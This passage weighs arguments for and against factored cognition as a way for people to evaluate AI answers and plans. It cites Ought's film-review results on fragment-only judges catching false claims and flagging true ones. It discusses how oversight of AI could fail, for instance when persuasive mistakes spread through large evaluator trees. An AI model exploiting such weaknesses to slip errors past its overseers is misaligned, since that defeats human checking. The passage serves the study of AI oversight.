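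Proponents of factored cognition can still reply that nobody has tested it under the conditions they have in mind. A research team could spend years writing and testing a manual for dividing questions, and every copy of a trained model could then follow it without further training, whereas a company has to train each new employee. They can add that only the evaluation of answers has to be divisible.

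Critics respond that writing such a manual may be as hard as the original problem. They add that evaluating an AI's plan can raise almost any question, so one part that nobody can divide could spoil the result. They also worry that in very large trees, even well-meaning people may pass on persuasive mistakes more often than dull truths, because each person passes on what seems important. Ordinary organisations have this problem too, and nobody knows whether better rules would solve it in a tree of millions.

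The crowd record does little to rule out a more modest use of factored cognition, which is picking out AI answers that need a closer look. In Ought's work on film reviews, judges who saw only fragments caught 24 of the 25 false claims under the most favourable settings. People could use the method this way if that result held for claims chosen by somebody else. But the judges would also have flagged 14 of the 24 true claims, and someone who could understand the whole answer would still have to check all the flagged claims.
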